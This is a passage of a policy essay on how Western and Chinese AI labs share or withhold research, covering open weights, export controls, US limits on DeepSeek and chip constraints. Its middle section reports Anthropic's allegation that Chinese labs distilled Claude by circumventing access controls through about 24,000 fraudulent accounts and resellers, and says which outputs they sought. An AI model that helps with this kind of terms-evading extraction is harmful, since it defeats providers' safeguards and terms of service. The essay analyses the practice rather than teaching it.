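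Mark Zuckerberg made a more openly commercial case in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed models. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run, much as other companies had helped lower the cost of server designs Meta had shared. He argued that, with competition so intense, Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving away any one model. Meta also did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away took little revenue from it.

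### Labs that opened and labs that closed

That last reason may explain why Meta changed course. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the risks of superintelligence meant Meta needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). A year later, Meta was selling developers access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, which Axios described as a quiet reversal of Meta's embrace of open weights. Safety may have played a part, but free copies of Muse Spark would also have competed with Meta's own product.

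Baidu became more open in 2025, although its founder, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) counts no Baidu releases on the Hugging Face site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as much as before, and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open ones. Hugging Face attributes these changes to DeepSeek's R1, which it says convinced Chinese companies that they could progress quickly through open releases even with few chips. However, the counts don't measure new knowledge, and a hundred uploads may contain fewer new methods than one DeepSeek report.

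Many labs publish selectively. Alibaba released dozens of Qwen models in 2025 but kept its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro without a technical report. Xiaomi published an unusual amount about MiMo-V2.6-Pro, including a detailed report and, as Brand and Lambert note, some of the reinforcement learning environments it used to train the model. Both companies released weights, but a leader could learn much more from Xiaomi's release.

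DeepSeek has been the most consistent. In the 2024 interview, Liang promised not to switch to closed models, and the October 2026 update to V4.1-Flash still has the permissive MIT licence. Brand and Lambert observe that other labs' licences are becoming more restrictive. Liang also said in 2024 that he had no short-term plans to raise money, but by 2026 he was seeking investors and preparing to list the company on a stock exchange. He reportedly paused the funding round and delayed the listing after the minutes leaked. If DeepSeek goes public, its shareholders may want it to keep its most profitable methods private.

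The leaders have become more secretive. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. These restrictions prolong the leads Google gains from unpublished work. They also make it harder to detect when Google uses followers' research, because papers in which its researchers might credit a follower's method appear late or never.

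### Distillation from the leaders' models

Although the leaders publish less, followers can still learn from their models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of learning from Claude this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). This violated Anthropic's terms of service, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

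| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which creates examples for teaching another model to reason. Other requests had Claude score answers against written criteria, so that it could act as the grader in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The labs reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

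Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check these records. Anthropic competes with all three labs and used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports, so it has a reason to emphasise their dependence on Claude. But its claims are detailed, and the behaviour it describes would make commercial sense for a lab trying to catch up.

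DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but later training stages use much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could noticeably change a model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set.

The dispute is partly about which uses of distillation are wrong. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, which labs commonly use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long-running debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. DeepSeek faced a similar suspicion in 2025 about its use of OpenAI's models. During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base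 model's web data could contain text written by other AI models. That answer concerns only R1, so it does not settle what DeepSeek later did with Claude.

### What followers could publish without Claude

Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on new accounts, building tools to detect distillation and sharing what it found with other labs. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. If the leaders blocked all distillation, the followers' models would probably improve more slowly. The followers' published research would be less affected, because much of it does not depend on answers from the leaders' models.

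Labs can compare attention designs, number formats and optimisers by training models on ordinary text, and R1-Zero learned mathematics without another model's answers. Research on agents and other work that software cannot easily grade is most at risk, since labs can use a strong outside model to write the tasks and judge the results. Followers could use their own models instead, but this would pass on those models' mistakes.

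If losing access to Claude weakened a follower's models, the follower would also have fewer customers and less money for experiments. Its results would be less convincing to a leader, since a training method that helps a weak agent may do nothing for a strong one. But a lab that secretly trains on Claude's answers has a reason to say little about its data, and it might describe that data more openly if it had to make its own. Liang's stated reasons for publishing don't depend on the leaders giving anything in return, so losing access to Claude would not by itself give DeepSeek a reason to stop publishing.

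### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could affect publication more directly. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to the commerce ministry's Q&A on the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China would ban exports of 14 of the 40, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. It would require licences for the other 26, including AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

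The controls apply when a restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese company that installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is exporting it and needs a licence. If foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or an API, the technology stays in China and the controls do not apply.

The ministry's controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so a leader could go on using everything that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have published so far. Companies that want to open-source restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry said would let them export almost as soon as they filed. The ministry did not explain how it would treat a paper that describes a restricted method for the first time without releasing any code. Many technical reports do this, so the final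 wording on such papers matters more for flow-back than the rules on installing models abroad.

Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Registration does not seem to take long. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state media, that by October 22, six days after the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad.

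Observers disagree about what Beijing intends. Brand and Lambert thought the alarmed reaction was overblown, and mention a view that the government mainly wants to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese AI startups, as Meta tried to do with Manus. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was making clear that it could. In July, according to Reuters, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

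That same month, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not decided how to balance the two. The October draft is consistent with that reading. It allows almost everything for now, but officials would learn through the licensing system what the labs are about to release. If they later decided that a method was too valuable or dangerous to share, they could stop issuing automatic licences for it without creating a new system.

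### US limits on DeepSeek's products

In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, but it did not publish the order until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover their national security systems, according to *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

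The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. Brand and Lambert ask whether it includes models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. They give the example of Nvidia, which has long relied on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models.

The order does not stop an engineer at OpenAI or Google from reading DeepSeek's papers and writing new code based on them. It might discourage a company that sells to civilian agencies from running DeepSeek's own software, such as FlashMLA or DeepGEMM, if officials consider that an "implementation". The company could then write its own code for the method, which would take longer and leave less evidence of where the idea came from.

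Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. American labs can still read about its experiments with multi-head latent attention (MLA) and sparse attention.

### Chip rules and future publications

US limits on chip exports affect how much research followers can do. In 2024, Liang said that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. The shortage also gave DeepSeek a reason to look for new designs that would produce stronger models from limited resources. Tighter rules would strengthen that incentive but leave fewer chips for testing ideas.

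DeepSeek has some ways around the limits. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. He said DeepSeek needed them less than larger Chinese companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

The Huawei chips alone could support a lot of research. 16,000 chips can supply as many chip-hours in about a week as DeepSeek-V3 took to train. If each were half as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used, a run of that size would take two weeks. In practice it would take longer, because DeepSeek also needs chips to serve customers, and because its investors asked more questions about training on Chinese hardware than about any other subject. Still, chip rules probably slow the followers' largest models more than the smaller experiments in which they develop new methods. The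 leaders would mainly lose the results of very large runs, which show whether a method still works at close to the size of the leaders' own models.

If DeepSeek switched to Huawei chips, the leaders could also use less of what it publishes. Its FP8 recipe needed little change to suit the leaders' H100s, but code written for Huawei's Ascend chips would be of little use to labs that run on Nvidia, Google or Amazon hardware. A more compact cache or a better reinforcement-learning algorithm would still be worth copying, because neither depends on who made the chip.
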